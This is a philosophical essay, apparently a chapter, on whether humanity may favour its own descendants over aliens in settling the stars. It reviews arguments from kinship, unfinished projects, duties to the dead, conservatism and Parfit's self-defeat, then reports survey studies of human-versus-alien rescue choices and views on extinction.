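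The idea has a limit for a single person, because most future people will be strangers to her, as most living people are. So Mogensen takes up the point of view of everyone now alive. Suppose Hiroko's son Kasei, Nadezhda's daughter Nikki and a stranger called Zoya are drowning, and the two parents can save exactly two of them, but only by working together. Neither parent has a reason to prefer saving the other's child to saving Zoya, yet together they have most reason to save Kasei and Nikki. Similarly, the next generation consists of *our* children, though very few of them are mine or yours, so from this shared point of view no future human is a stranger.

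This avoids the problem of genetic dilution, because everyone now alive will jointly be the source of all later human genes, however little each person contributes. It also gives humanity as a whole a reason to prefer its descendants to aliens. Riedener doubts that it makes sense to call entire generations related to one another. Mogensen leaves open how a group comes to have such reasons. He notes that parents can't simply transfer their reasons to humanity, because humanity is not one of Kasei's parents.

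Even if the collective view works, the reason it gives us for partiality weakens with time. Parfit pointed out that kinship adds to the concern we owe everyone, so we should never count a remote descendant for less than a living stranger. A constant discount rate of 1.5% a year breaks this rule. It would make one of us count for as much as 1,710 people living 500 years from now, or about three million living 1,000 years from now. Mogensen finds even the first figure excessive, and thinks it plausible that a future person's weight should never fall below 1/500 of ours. He argues that this limit applies even if all living humans count as kin, because we might have discovered unrelated humans on other planets, and it is morally arbitrary that we haven't.

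At a weight of 1/500 each, a trillion distant descendants would together count for as much as two billion of us. But they would get that weight even as strangers, and a trillion aliens should get the same if they are persons like the humans on Mogensen's other planets. The descendants' only advantage is whatever remains of the extra weight for kinship, which shrinks with every generation. Kinship can explain why we should care more about our grandchildren than about aliens, but it gives us very little reason to prefer that our descendants, rather than aliens, live in space a million years from now.

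### When descendants are stranger than aliens

Riedener thinks we have reason to care less about people in the far future than about living people to whom we have no tie, because people in the far future will probably be radically different from us. On this view, time itself isn't a reason to care less. If the whole universe froze at midnight for a thousand years and then carried on, you would have just as much reason as before to buy a present for your partner's birthday.

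One of Riedener's arguments concerns authenticity. He gives the example of Leah, who teaches Zen but finds meditation tedious and doesn't really believe the philosophy. She organizes her life around something whose value she can't appreciate. He thinks we would be in a similar position if we devoted ourselves to the far future. Our descendants might sense magnetic fields and enjoy "schmusic", which consists of magnets moving around the audience in patterns. They might merge with one another as the highest form of friendship. We can't appreciate such goods or even name most of them, so we would be working for our descendants' welfare with no idea what it consisted of.

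Another argument concerns whether our descendants' good lives give meaning to our own. In one example, Egan donates sperm to a clinic, and Djamila raises the child, Imani, with great care. When Egan meets Imani, he says that her good life gives as much meaning to his life as it does to Djamila's. This seems wrong, because Imani's virtues and friendships reflect Djamila's efforts and values, and hardly reflect Egan's. We are even further removed from people living a million years from now than Egan is from Imani. Riedener compares us to a Neanderthal whose life supposedly gets as much meaning from our enjoyment of classical music as from the warmth she gave her own children.

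The argument about authenticity depends on the view that a good life consists at least partly of goods other than pleasure, such as friendship and achievement. If pleasure were all that mattered, we would know what we were promoting, whoever felt it. Family life also gives us a reason to doubt the argument. A tone-deaf grandfather can pay for his granddaughter's violin lessons without being a fraud like Leah, because he loves *her* and wants her to have what she values. But this reply works only if there is a particular person to love, and we have no such person among our distant descendants.

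Riedener is arguing about how to divide our efforts between the present and the future, but the argument also has consequences for aliens. We could not appreciate the good lives of aliens who were as strange to us as the lovers of schmusic, but some aliens might have friendships much like ours and music we could hear. By the standard of authenticity, it would be easier to care about those aliens than about our remote descendants. The argument about meaning gives more support to partiality towards descendants, who would at least owe their existence to us, but Egan can say the same about Imani. Riedener also allows that the flourishing of the species might be worth caring about apart from the welfare of individuals. A defender of the human future could build on that, but would still have to explain why the species should be ours.

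### Projects that need someone to come after us

Other philosophers begin with what people are doing now. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks you to suppose that you will live a full life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. He also considers the world of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody can have children and humanity is slowly dying out. Your own life is not cut short in either case, yet Scheffler thinks many people would lose heart. They would see little point in starting a long search for a cancer cure, and even writing a novel or restoring a town square might seem hollow. He concludes that much of what we value depends on other people living after us. Altshuler's *The Significance of Future Generations* similarly answers the old joke about what future generations have ever done for us by saying that they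 help give our lives value and meaning.

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler adds that many of us love humanity and want the things we value to last. This gives living people their own reason to want humanity to have a future, whether or not more happy lives make the universe better. It also avoids the problem about identities, because the reason doesn't depend on who the future people are. A medical researcher, for example, needs successors but no particular ones.

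Whether aliens could take over a human project depends on the project, and a good many would survive the change. Suppose the last generation in the infertile world learns that friendly aliens, who have studied our broadcasts for years, plan to move into our cities and carry on whichever of our projects interest them. A cancer researcher would get little comfort from this, because the aliens would have no use for a cure for human cancers. An astronomer might be delighted that someone would be using her star catalogue. A poet who writes in Portuguese would probably want to know how well the aliens understood the language.

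The reliance on future people that Scheffler describes also doesn't extend very far into the future. His asteroid is so depressing because it arrives only thirty days after one's death. If it were due in a million years, the cancer researcher would go back to work, since by then her cure would have helped everyone it was ever going to help. Most present projects depend on the next few generations, not on distant descendants around other stars.

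Resemblance also matters on Scheffler's account. Knutzen (2023) observes in *Unfinished Business* that the account is about preserving what people are already attached to, a form of life with a particular culture and history. It gives no reason to want that culture to change at all. Remote descendants who had forgotten our form of life would not be preserving it, whereas aliens who had learned it might be.

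### Who may finish humanity's business?

Knutzen tries to explain why change might matter, starting from a remark Jonathan Bennett made in 1978. Bennett didn't think the happiness of possible people was a reason to create them, but he felt it would be a shame if humanity's story stopped soon, because it had been exciting and some of its long-term endeavours weren't finished.

On Knutzen's account, what matters is progress on valuable projects that have a goal and are already under way. His main example is science, whose goal is the systematic understanding of nature. He assumes that art has no such goal, so we can ask whether it would be good to continue art but not whether it would be good to complete it. Science is like a relay race that lasts many lifetimes, in which the early runners share in the victory even though they die before the last runner finishes.

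Knutzen thinks the value of finishing goes beyond making people better off. If later generations found a single theory of all the physical forces and were no happier for it, their success would still make humanity's future more meaningful. To the objection that this is like arranging a chain of lights in a beautiful pattern that nobody will ever see, he answers that science, unlike the lights, is organized around something people already value and gives meaning to those who take part. Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, questions the step from meaning in individual lives to meaning in humanity's future. Masny argues that if a meaningful future is anything like a meaningful life, it gives us substantially different reasons to prevent extinction from the ones Knutzen describes.

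Knutzen writes that the work doesn't depend on particular people and that different human beings could carry it out. He is writing about extinction and doesn't discuss aliens, but it is hard to see why those who continue the work have to be human. Suppose that aliens find our physics journals after we are gone and work from them until they have the final theory. It would be odd to say that the business was still unfinished.

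Suppose that aliens who have never heard of us reach the same theory by themselves. If what matters is that someone understands nature, the aliens have achieved that. Knutzen leans this way when he says we can find such achievements important whether or not we contributed to them. If it matters that *our* effort succeeds, we would have reason to regret failing, as a relay team does when it drops the baton and a rival wins. That is a reason to prefer a future that builds on our work. It favours human descendants over aliens who know nothing about us, but only if those descendants continue our science, and it doesn't favour them over aliens who inherit our journals.

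The reason would also disappear if humanity ever completed all its valuable projects. Knutzen accepts that human extinction would then not be bad on his account, which he offers as only part of the explanation of why extinction is bad. Contact with aliens could lead us to complete those projects sooner. For example, a radio message containing the whole of physics would quickly finish one of our greatest projects.

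### What the dead could complain about

If humanity chose not to continue, its would-be descendants would never exist, so they could have no complaint. Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that the choice would still wrong the dead. Our forebears gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, and causing extinction would make their sacrifices less worthwhile.

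Kaczmarek and Beard support this with a case about a liver donation. Jeff is very ill through no fault of his own. Michael, a stranger, gives him part of his liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies within four months. Most of us think Jeff has wronged Michael by wasting his gift. Kaczmarek and Beard infer that people who benefit from a great sacrifice have a duty to make the most of it, although this duty can't require a greater sacrifice than the original one.

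Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, argues that it isn't clear what realizing the benefits of a sacrifice involves, and that the argument relies on an unsupported assumption about the benefits of being brought into existence. She compares our position to that of neighbours who receive a million dollars from someone hoping they will set up a college fund for their children. She says they betray no trust if they spend it on a new kitchen, because they never agreed to anything. Kaczmarek and Beard answer that the neighbours do betray a trust, but may be justified if going without the kitchen would be too great a burden. They say it matters whether people respond to the reasons a sacrifice creates, not whether they follow the giver's wishes.

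That answer makes it harder to use their account in favour of humans. Suppose a doctor died while testing a vaccine on herself. She probably imagined human children growing up healthy. But if her wishes don't settle what we owe her, it shouldn't matter who benefits, provided her sacrifice does as much good. Aliens who used her methods to protect their own children would also make her death more worthwhile. As with science, the account favours those who have received something from our past, whether or not they are human. An alien civilization that has received nothing from Earth can't redeem anyone's sacrifice here, however well it flourishes.

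The arguments of Scheffler, Knutzen, and Kaczmarek and Beard can therefore all give us some reason to prefer descendants who remember us to aliens who have never heard of us. In each case the reason is that these descendants inherit something from us, but aliens could also inherit it, and remote human descendants could lose it.

### Keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen had a different reason for wanting humanity to stay, which was his conservatism about value. In an essay published in 2011, after his death, he defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that exist, even when we could replace them with something better. Pugh and colleagues illustrate this with the Great Pyramid of Giza. Suppose we could build a more beautiful pyramid, but only by tearing down the old one. Cohen could accept that the new pyramid would be better and still think we should keep the old one. A large enough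 gain can outweigh the bias, though even then it would be right to mourn the loss.

Cohen called this particular valuing, and distinguished it from personal valuing, which depends on a thing's connection with the person who values it. For example, a family may keep a rickety dining table because a beloved grandfather built it. Cohen thought that both apply to human beings, because human beings are valuable creatures of a certain kind and also because "they are us". He wouldn't even want genetic engineering to remove all our bad features, such as envy, partly because they belong to the package we cherish.

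Critics suspect that this is only status quo bias, the tendency to prefer the current state of things just because it is current. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a reversal test for this bias in 2006. They ask anyone who thinks that increasing some quantity, such as human intelligence, would be bad whether reducing it would be good. Someone who rejects both changes has to explain why the present level is best. If she can't, we should suspect bias.

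Cohen has an answer, because he never claimed that the present level was best. Someone can refuse to swap her old dog for a cleverer or duller one because she is attached to it, without thinking its intelligence is ideal. Jacob Nebel argued in 2015 that favouring the status quo can be rational for this kind of reason, if we have special reason to preserve valuable things that already exist. The test still works against people who say that change would make the world worse when they are merely attached to what they have.

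We can apply a similar test to the thousand stars. Suppose humans are on course to settle them, and someone objects to a plan to give them to aliens instead. Then suppose aliens are on course to settle them, and ask her about a plan to give them to humans. If she objects to that plan too, she is defending whatever is already going to happen. If she wants humans to have the stars in both cases, her preference isn't status quo bias, but Cohen's conservatism can't fully explain it either.

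Conservatism can also give humans a reason to preserve an alien civilization, just as anyone can have a reason to preserve the Great Pyramid, whoever built it. If aliens already live among the thousand stars, then on Cohen's view we should leave them there, even if human settlers would do somewhat better. If humans had died out and left only frozen embryos, the view would favour keeping the living aliens over replacing them with new humans. If nobody has settled the region yet, it contains no civilization to conserve.

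Personal valuing looks more promising for the human side, because aliens are not us. But we can't cherish things that don't exist yet, and that includes the trillion settlers. The best reply is that we cherish humanity itself, which exists now and would live on in its future members. A cathedral can survive the replacement of every stone but not gradual conversion into an airport, and a million years of change could do something similar to humanity. Conservatism gives us a reason to want our descendants to stay recognisably human, and to regret the change if they are going to become lovers of schmusic.

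### Aliens who will exist whatever we do

A person-affecting view that counts only those who will exist whatever we choose can favour aliens over humanity's descendants. Our choices affect who our distant descendants will be, so they don't count on this view, but many aliens may exist whatever we choose.

Nothing we do can affect a distant planet sooner than light could reach it. If aliens live a thousand light-years away, the same individuals will be born there over the next thousand years whatever happens on Earth. After that, even slight disturbances from Earth could begin to change who is born. But the aliens already alive by then will exist whatever we do, and if they live for many centuries, a later message or visit from Earth could still help them.

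Suppose we could either prepare such a message or spend the same resources on ensuring that a trillion humans will someday live among the stars. On this view, the benefit to the aliens counts directly. The wishes of people alive today also count, and so do any of those people who might live long enough to travel to the stars. The trillion settlers have no weight of their own, however good their lives would be and however closely they would resemble us.

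## How much may the preference weigh, and may aliens have the same one?

Suppose that shared history, unfinished projects or plain loyalty gives us some reason to prefer human descendants to aliens. To find out how strong that reason is, we have to imagine making the alien future better and see when the improvement outweighs it.

### A tie-breaker or a weight

Suppose the human future is worth 100 units and the alien one 100 + *d*. Someone who treats human origin only as a tie-breaker favours the humans when *d* is 0, but favours the aliens if *d* is any higher. Someone who gives human welfare extra weight, say by multiplying it by 1.1, counts the human future as 110 and favours it as long as *d* is below 10.

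The table shows what this means if each unit stands for a trillion good lives.

| *d* | Good lives lost if humans get the region | Tie-breaker favours | Weight of 1.1 favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Humans | Humans |
| 0.001 | 1 billion | Aliens | Humans |
| 9 | 9 trillion | Aliens | Humans |
| 10 | 10 trillion | Aliens | Neither |
| 20 | 20 trillion | Aliens | Aliens |

Even a weight of 1.1 permits someone to forgo almost ten trillion good lives. If McMahan's "marginally more" meant a weight of only 1.001, it would still permit forgoing nearly a hundred billion, about twelve times the number of people alive today.

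Extra weight on human welfare multiplies suffering as well as happiness, so it can also count against a human future. Suppose both civilizations would be miserable, with the human future worth −10 and the alien one −10.5. With a weight of 1.1, the human future counts as −11, so someone who cares more about humans should hope that the aliens get the region, even though the alien future would be slightly worse before weighting. If she still wants humans to have it, she wants the human line to continue, which is different from caring more about the people in it.

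### Does a small weight stay harmless on a large scale?

In an ordinary rescue, a weight of 1.1 makes little difference. You may save ten humans instead of ten aliens, but ten humans and eleven aliens count equally. The weight favors saving fewer lives only in larger rescues, starting with eleven humans against twelve aliens.

Someone who accepts ordinary partiality can still reject the step from the small rescue to the thousand stars. A defender of the preference might say that scale changes nothing, because if you may save eleven humans instead of twelve aliens, you may do so again tomorrow, and after enough rescues you will have forgone ten trillion lives. But partiality within families has a limit. A father who gives his daughter's life a weight of 101 will save her instead of a hundred strangers. Many people would think this excessive, but he has only one daughter, so the loss can't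 grow. Partiality towards a species has no such limit, because the loss grows with the number of humans. Someone who rejects the step might say that humans may put themselves first until they have enough for a good future, and that everyone counts equally after that.

How much the preference may weigh also depends on whether the aliens already exist. Letting ten trillion living aliens die for the sake of a smaller number of humans would be appalling. If the aliens will exist only if we choose the alien future, a person-affecting view can allow the preference much more weight, but a total utilitarian counts the loss of good lives in both cases.

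Strict impartiality also has consequences at this scale that are hard to accept. Baum (2016), in *The Ethics of Outer Space*, argues that the species we are born into is a coincidence. Considering what should happen if humanity met aliens capable of much better experiences, he says that humanity could destroy itself to give them more room. He admits that this may sound absurd, but compares it to other sacrifices for the greater good. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, also reject favouring a species for its own sake, but they recognize the intuition that it is unfair and too demanding to ask people to bring about their own deaths and those of everyone they care about. This intuition concerns people who are already alive, so it does not support a preference for humans, rather than aliens, to settle uninhabited star systems.

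### Declining to help, taking and evicting

We can use a weight to compare results, but common-sense partiality also depends on what we do to get them. A mother may pay for her son's piano lessons even if the money would do more for a stranger's child. If she reaches a ferry first, she may take the last three places for her own children, even if another family wants them. Most people would object if she took six places so that her children could lie down, especially if the other family was fleeing a flood. She may not throw the other family's children overboard, even to make room for her own.

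The same distinctions apply to aliens:

- **Declining to benefit them.** Humans might keep a useful invention to themselves, or bring about a human civilization when they could have brought about an alien one instead. Common-sense partiality permits this kind of choice most readily, although the size of the benefit can still matter.
- **Taking resources they would use.** Humans might settle empty stars that an alien species was planning to settle. Partiality permits this within the limits of fairness. If the aliens' own sun is dying and humans already have a hundred other regions, being human is a poor excuse for taking this one too.
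- **Harming or displacing them.** Humans might drive out aliens who already live there. Partiality to family does not generally permit this. Lange's possible exception was for close relatives.

In all three cases the human future might be worth 100 and the alien one 109. A weight of 1.1 would raise the human future to 110, which would favor evicting the aliens just as it would favor keeping the invention. Anyone who uses a weight therefore needs separate limits on what humans may do to others. These limits also protect humans, because aliens who could produce 109 units where we produce 100 would not be entitled to evict us to gain the extra nine.

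### The same reason in alien hands

If everyone has a reason to promote the future of their own species, aliens have a reason to promote theirs, and there is no contradiction in this. Two mothers watching a school race can each hope her own child wins. They can't both get what they want, but neither is mistaken, and each can understand why the other is cheering. They would contradict each other only if each claimed her child's victory was the better result for everybody.

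But someone who prefers the human future out of loyalty has to grant aliens the same weight that she claims for herself. If she may forgo nine trillion alien lives in favour of a human future, an alien may forgo nine trillion human lives in favour of an alien one. Someone who finds the second choice outrageous has a reason to doubt the first. (Psychologists have asked people whether other species may favour their own, but the principle is consistent whatever people answer.)

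Suppose the human future would be worth 100 and the alien one 100 + *d*. If both species give their own future a weight of 1.1, humans claim the region whenever *d* is below 10, and aliens claim it whenever *d* is above about −9.1, since 1.1 × (100 + *d*) is then more than 100. They disagree only when their futures would be nearly equal in value, and otherwise agree that the region should go to the species that would use it better. If both use a weight of 2, they disagree whenever *d* is between −50 and 100. Two species that use a tie-breaker disagree only when *d* is exactly 0, and then they can toss a coin without losing anything.

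Even a species that cares only about itself may have reason to toss a coin rather than fight. Suppose the region would be worth 100 units to whoever got it, and a war over it would destroy 30. If each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 35 units from a war and 50 from a coin toss. This assumes that the loser of the toss would keep its word.

### When favouring your own is worse for your own

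In *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, Parfit asks whether a morality could tell us to act in ways that make us achieve our own moral aims less well. As Hammerton (2020) explains Parfit's idea in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, a theory is directly collectively self-defeating if we achieve the aims it gives us less well when we all successfully follow it than when none of us does. In one of Parfit's cases, two parents can each save either their own child from a small harm or the other's child from a larger one. Whatever the other parent does, each child is better off if its own parent saves it from the small harm. But if both parents save their own child, both children suffer the larger harm.

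The same thing could happen to two species. Suppose the empty region nearest to us would suit aliens better, and the one nearest to them would suit us better. Each species can settle its nearest region and get 10 units from it, or leave it to the other, which would get 15.

| | Aliens settle the region near them | Aliens leave it to humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans settle the region near us** | Humans 10, aliens 10 | Humans 25, aliens 0 |
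| **Humans leave it to aliens** | Humans 0, aliens 25 | Humans 15, aliens 15 |

Humans get 10 more units by settling the nearby region, whatever the aliens do, and the aliens are in the same position. Each species gets 10 if both do what is best for their own, but 15 if both help the other.

This happens more easily the stronger the partiality is. With a weight of 1.1, humans would count their own 10 units as 11, which is still less than 15, so they would leave the region to the aliens unless their weight was above 1.5. A weight of 1.1 causes the problem only when the other species would gain between 10 and 11 units. If it would gain 10.9, for example, each species loses only 0.9 by favouring its own. A tie-breaker never causes the problem, since it applies only when the two gains are equal. So Parfit's argument counts heavily against strong partiality and hardly at all against the weak kind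 that philosophers have tried to defend for humanity.

Philosophers also disagree about whether self-defeat is an objection to a theory. Parfit did not think it refuted the theory that each person should rationally pursue their own interests. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, compares someone who holds that theory to an investment adviser, who never promises that her advice will work if everyone follows it. Parfit thought moral theories were different because morality is a collective code. Adams replies that Parfit hasn't shown common-sense morality to be self-defeating, and that it wouldn't fail on its own terms even if it were.

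Whether loyalty is a duty or a permission matters a lot for the human preference. If humans and aliens each have a duty to put their own species first, they can get 15 each only by both acting wrongly. Hammerton discusses a principle from Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau that rules this out. They say that a moral theory must never give each of us more reason to prefer the world in which everyone acts wrongly to the one in which everyone acts rightly. But if the two species are merely permitted to favour their own, they can help each other without acting wrongly.

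Parfit's solution was to revise common-sense morality. When a rule is self-defeating, we should ideally all do what will better achieve the aims of each of us, and each of us should do our part if enough others will. With two species, "enough" means that the other one must cooperate. For a larger case, suppose ten civilizations can each spend their resources on themselves, for a gain of 10, or on a shared defence against exploding stars, which gives 4 to each of the ten. If two contribute, each contributor gets 8, less than the 10 it would have had if nobody had contributed. If three contribute, each contributor gets 12, so three is enough. If all ten do, each gets 40. A civilization that held back while the other nine contributed would get 46, but under Parfit's revision it should still contribute.

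This revision may not change much. Adams cites Arthur Kuflik, who argued that common-sense morality already contains it. For example, under common-sense morality, poor fishermen who are each trying to feed their children from a declining stock of fish should agree on limits if they can. Anyone who keeps fishing freely when enough of the others are holding back is acting unfairly. Parfit accepted this argument.

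Hammerton shows that the idea also works for a theory on which each of us should bring about the outcome that is best relative to us. Such a theory can rank outcomes in which everyone cooperates above outcomes in which they don't. Humans would then have to rank 15 units for each species above 25 for humans and none for aliens. Many people would, but probably because they think the equal outcome is fairer, and someone who cares this much about fairness is no longer guided by loyalty alone.

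None of this settles who should get the thousand stars. If there is room for only one civilization and nothing to trade, no arrangement gives each species more than it would get by favouring its own. Adams points out more generally that Parfit's revision doesn't apply to the cases where common-sense morality and consequentialism disagree most deeply. Parfit also conceded that his argument couldn't force people to accept a fully impartial theory, on which everyone should pursue everyone's aims. Someone can therefore accept his revision and still hope that humans get the stars.

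### Agreements, borders and impartial rules

Humans and aliens could avoid the worse result by agreeing to exchange regions, but neither could easily check that the other was keeping the agreement. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, point out that exchanging messages with a planet only fifty light years away would take a century. If the aliens there broke the agreement, humans on Earth wouldn't find out for at least fifty years.

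An agreement also needs two parties that can each offer or threaten something. Humans have had radio for only about a century, so Baum and colleagues think any aliens we meet will probably have had advanced technology for much longer and would almost certainly win a fight. In his later article, Baum warns that we shouldn't count on trading with them, "just as chickens cannot count on trading with us". Only their own morality would stop aliens that powerful from taking both regions.

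Dividing up space might satisfy both sides more easily, because there is so much of it. Baum and Owe suggest preserving Earth and its surroundings for humans and other life from Earth, and using the rest of the accessible universe to produce as much value as possible. The Milky Way alone has at least a hundred billion stars, so if humans kept a thousand of them, they would give up at least 99.999999%. Baum and Owe think humans could perhaps even keep the whole Milky Way without losing much of the total value, since there are at least a hundred billion other galaxies. They note that Nick Bostrom made a similar proposal in 2014, and they consider the case for such a division strong but not definitive.

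They are discussing what humans should do with the universe, but the idea also applies to bargaining with aliens. Suppose the thousand stars had room for both species and would be worth 100 units in human hands and 110 in alien hands. An equal split would produce 50 + 55 = 105 units, five fewer than if the aliens had everything. If humans kept only ten stars, the total would be 109.9. Giving humans a limited share sacrifices very little value even if they insist on it absolutely, whereas a weight of 1.1 can lead to the loss of trillions of lives. A share is therefore easier to defend, but it is also a less ambitious goal, because it allows most of the future to belong to someone else.

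Impartial reasons can also support a rule that each species should look after its own. Baum says he might carry a neighbour's groceries but not those of someone in another city, because he can do more good nearby, not because the neighbour counts for more. Similarly, humans know a lot about human medicine and nothing about alien medicine. If each species' efforts would bring itself 10 units of benefit but the other only 6, both do better when each takes care of itself. This rule permits considerable partiality in practice. But it doesn't favour giving humans the thousand stars, because the reason for it no longer holds when aliens would do as much or more good with the same resources.

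### Selfish and universalist civilizations

Baum and colleagues distinguish two kinds of civilization that we might meet. A selfish one places intrinsic value only on itself, including its own lives and welfare, so it gives outsiders a weight of 0. A universalist one values whatever it cares about, such as life or happiness, equally in every civilization, so it gives everyone a weight of 1. A species that gave its own members a weight of 1.1 and outsiders 1 would be much closer to the universalists, and one that favored its own members only to break ties would be closer still.

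Baum and colleagues think that both selfish and universalist aliens could harm us or leave us alone. A selfish civilization that was expanding as fast as it could would probably use up Earth's resources and destroy us if we got in its way, but one that lived sustainably might have no use for Earth. Universalists might calculate that they could support more lives by destroying us and using our resources more efficiently. They might also see how quickly humans are expanding, decide that we will one day threaten other civilizations, and attack while we are still weak. They could do either without any bias against us, so impartiality between species doesn't protect anyone from being displaced or destroyed unless it comes with a rule against harming them.

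Baum (2010), in *Universalist ethics in extraterrestrial encounter*, considers what might happen if both civilizations were universalists. They might cooperate or ignore each other, or one might sacrifice itself for the other. They might even race to be the first to commit suicide. In his 2016 version, humans value pleasant experiences and discover that the aliens are better at having them, while the aliens value flourishing ecosystems and decide that humans are better at looking after them. Each civilization then wants to make way for the other. If they were fifty light years apart, both could destroy themselves before either heard what the other had done, and neither would get the outcome it wanted.

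This case shows a limit to Parfit's argument for impartiality. Impartial theories avoid being self-defeating because they give everyone the same aims. But two civilizations can be impartial between species and still have different aims because they disagree about what is good. Both civilizations would have survived if each had been a little more attached to its own survival.

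## What do people prefer, and does their preference count as evidence?

Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment that had people choose between a future for humanity's descendants and an equally flourishing one for aliens or AI systems. Psychologists have asked people whom they would rescue if a human and an alien were both in danger, and how bad it would be if humanity died out. But a rescue concerns individuals who already exist, and psychologists who ask about extinction rarely mention anyone who might take humanity's place.

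### A human or an Atlan?

Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) recruited 2,217 Americans online for the six studies in *Humans first*, and 1,919 remained after exclusions. In most scenarios, two individuals urgently needed help but only one could get it. Participants said which one they ethically ought to help.

In one study, 253 people imagined that scientists had enhanced some humans and chimpanzees. When the human and the chimpanzee had equal mental capacities, 70% put the human first, 27% thought both choices were equally right and 3% put the chimpanzee first. When the chimpanzee had greater capacities, 53% still put the human first and 29% put the chimpanzee first.

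Another study, which comes closer to the alien case, asked 559 people about humans and either monkeys or an invented extraterrestrial species called the Atlans. When typical Atlans were described as having complex language, culture and politics, as humans do, 55% of people favoured the humans, 36% would toss a coin and 9% favoured the Atlans, based on each person's average answer across four dilemmas. The results were much the same when typical Atlans were described as having only basic minds, which counts against the idea that people judge individuals by what is normal for their kind.

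The monkeys did much worse than the Atlans, with 85% of participants favouring the humans over them. *Children Prioritize Humans over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks, Caviola and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that people feel less compassion for creatures more distantly related to us. If that explained the results, the monkeys should have done better than the Atlans, who aren't related to us at all. Caviola and colleagues tentatively suggest that people have a separate bias against animals. If so, the many studies of how people treat animals lead us to overestimate how much people would favour humans over aliens.

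People were also less willing to harm Atlans than to pass them over. In a study of 249 people, 63% would help a human before an Atlan, but only 35% would harm an Atlan to help a human. The comparison isn't perfect, because people unwilling to harm the Atlan could do nothing, while both options in the helping version required them to act. Still, the result fits the common view that we may favor our own when choosing whom to help, but that this partiality seldom justifies harming someone.

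These studies reveal little about how much weight people give to being human. They put one individual on each side, so someone who used species only to break ties would give the same answer as someone who would let ten Atlans die to save one human. The answer scale also ran from "definitely" one individual to "definitely" the other, with a coin toss in the middle, so it had no obvious place for someone who thinks we may favour humans but don't have to.

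### Whom should an Atlan save?

People who would save the human might think that everyone should favour their own species, a view that Caviola and colleagues call species-relativism. Or they might think that humans matter more no matter who is choosing, which is species-absolutism. To tell these views apart, the researchers varied the rescuer's species. They asked 214 people about humans, Atlans and another alien species, the Bredlans, all with equally advanced minds. About half judged what a human rescuer should do, and the rest judged what an Atlan rescuer should do.

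| Rescuer | Choice | Save the first | Toss a coin | Save the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human or Atlan | 55.8% | 43.2% | 1.0% |
| Atlan | Atlan or human | 40.1% | 46.3% | 13.6% |
| Human | Human or Bredlan | 48.1% | 50.9% | 1.0% |
| Atlan | Atlan or Bredlan | 45.5% | 48.2% | 6.3% |
| Atlan | Human or Bredlan | 18.2% | 71.8% | 10.0% |
| Human | Atlan or Bredlan | 2.9% | 95.2% | 1.9% |

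Only 14% of people gave the species-absolutist answer that an Atlan should save a human over another Atlan, while 40% thought it should save its own kind. Pure species-relativism doesn't fit the results either, because more people (56%) thought a human should save the human. People also leaned slightly towards saving the human when an Atlan had to choose between a human and a Bredlan, neither of which is its own kind. Caviola and colleagues expected religious people to be more absolutist, but found no such link.

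Because each participant considered only one kind of rescuer, we can't tell how many of those who let humans favour humans would also have let Atlans favour Atlans. The averages could come from a mix of consistent relativists and a smaller group who would let only humans favour their own species. A large minority seem to have been impartial, since between 43% and 51% wanted a coin toss even when the rescuer's own species was involved.

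An earlier study asked 394 people about a scenario in which chimpanzees and cognitively impaired humans of similar ability were trapped in a building with too little food. When participants had to choose between the two groups, 79% thought a human rescuer should feed the humans, and 60% thought a chimpanzee rescuer should feed the chimpanzees. Here too, people extended the right to favour one's own species to non-humans, but less readily than to humans.

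### Children who would save the pigs

Wilks and colleagues asked 622 people, adults and children aged five to nine, to choose between saving humans and saving dogs or pigs. Almost all the adults would save one human over a hundred dogs or pigs. Many of the children valued a dog's life as much as a human's. They cared less about pigs, but most would still save ten pigs over one human.

Because the numbers varied, this study does measure weight, and adults give humans enormous weight. But it concerns animals, which differ from humans in much more than species. Children might care less than adults about species, or less about intelligence. In *Becoming speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations with dilemmas that varied both species and cognitive capacity. On either explanation, young children don't fully share adults' strong preference for humans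 over animals, which suggests that people partly learn it.

### How bad would extinction be?

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested a version of Parfit's question about the two wars. The researchers divided 1,251 British and 855 American participants between five versions of the question. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The table shows how many agreed with Parfit that it was greater between the second and third.

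| Version | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but any survivors' descendants would live in a lasting utopia | 77% | 67% |

Without a prompt, most people seem to focus mainly on the deaths. Nobody dies in the infertility version, so it is the closest to the choice between two future civilizations. It roughly doubled agreement with Parfit in Britain, but the American increase was smaller and not statistically significant.

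The promise of utopia had the largest effect, so the quality of the future matters to people. But the utopia was a human one, and participants read that extinction would mean the end of all human knowledge and culture. They may have wanted a wonderful future of any kind, or specifically a human one. One more version could help separate these by adding that aliens would build an equally good civilization on Earth if humanity died out. If agreement then fell from 77% to around 23%, that would suggest the British participants care mostly about there being a good future, whereas agreement near 77% would suggest they care that the future is human.

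More recent surveys leave the same gap. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, and a Chinese sample of 143 about humanity dying out within a hundred years. In each sample, between 66% and 70% called this bad, fewer than 10% called it good, and between a fifth and just over a quarter said it would be neither.

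The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die. Most participants pictured a catastrophe that killed everyone with great suffering, although on average participants thought extinction bad even without it. None of these reasons implies that humans matter more than aliens, since Atlans could give the same reasons for dreading their own extinction.

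### Do people care only about capacities?

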